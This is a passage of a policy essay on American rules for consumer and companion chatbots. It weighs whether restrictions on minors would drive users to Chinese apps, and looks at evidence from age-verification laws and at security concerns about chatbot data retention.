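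The effect of emotional attachment is harder to judge. A companion chatbot that someone has confided in every night for a year might plausibly persuade them better than a stranger in an experiment would, though this is a guess. A government worried about foreign influence would have more reason to fear a Chinese companion app than a Chinese coding assistant.

### Would an American rule help Chinese apps abroad?

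Since American chatbot laws cover only users in America, a company can sell a different version abroad. It may still prefer to offer one version everywhere, because maintaining several costs money and a teenager harming himself abroad would also bring bad publicity. OpenAI began rolling out its system for estimating users' ages worldwide in January 2026, well before California's stricter law.

Suppose American companies apply a ban on romantic chatbots for minors worldwide. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users are minors and three-quarters of those live abroad, the ban would reach 90 million foreign teenagers. If a tenth of those teenagers switched to a Chinese app as a result, OpenAI would lose 9 million users, or 0.75% of its total. Both one-tenth figures are guesses.

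Restrictions push some people to less restricted services. David Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), studied American states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose by 24%. Teenagers who want a virtual girlfriend might respond to chatbot restrictions in the same way.

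That is the best evidence against chatbot safeguards and should be taken seriously by people who favour them, but it has limits. Pornhub withdrew from many of those states, whereas a general chatbot would remain available without one kind of conversation. Users could also switch to the other site because the states failed to enforce the law against it. Enforcement against Talkie through the app stores would deal with part of this problem in America, but America has no such power abroad, where a Chinese companion app could pick up some of the users.

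The evidence that safeguards increase use is weaker than supporters of safeguards imply. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that success depends on deploying AI widely while earning the public's trust, which is close to the Heritage Foundation's case for child-safety rules. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a safer chatbot gains users. The Italian cases are better evidence because regulators acted on their distrust and a company had to respond. They suggest that safeguards can keep a market open, even if they don't increase demand for a chatbot.

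The two effects also concern different people. A hospital or school system choosing a supplier presumably cares about safeguards, while a 15-year-old looking for a less inhibited companion doesn't. On Ding's account, a rule that wins a few such institutions but loses some of these teenagers probably helps the country, because the institutions' choices matter for diffusion and the teenagers' choices hardly do.

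### Rules that help security

Security is the strongest reason to regard a consumer chatbot as strategic, but it supports more regulation. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 because of the data the app collected. Neither treated the security risk as a reason to loosen the rules for American apps such as Instagram.

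American officials distinguish between controlling an app and controlling the computing behind it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, which starts to close the cloud gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social-media user sees next, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption covers recommenders rather than chatbots, but it suggests that a consumer product's popularity does not by itself make its computing strategic.

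Several product rules would directly reduce the security risk. Limiting how long a chatbot may remember a conversation would leave less data for a foreign government to obtain, and banning chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence would make it harder for any company to exploit users' trust. California's rules on minors' data and memory already apply to Talkie as well as ChatGPT, but an American regulator would struggle to check what data a Chinese company has deleted. A government might therefore still want to keep some foreign apps off official phones.

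Rules limited to minors also miss many of the people a spy would care about, such as a 19-year-old soldier who tells a companion chatbot where his unit is going. That conversation can be a security risk even if the company storing it isn't Chinese. In 2018 journalists and researchers found that the American fitness app Strava had revealed the outlines of military bases by publishing a map of its users' runs. A hostile government can also steal data from an American company, so the security argument for limiting what chatbots store applies to ChatGPT too.
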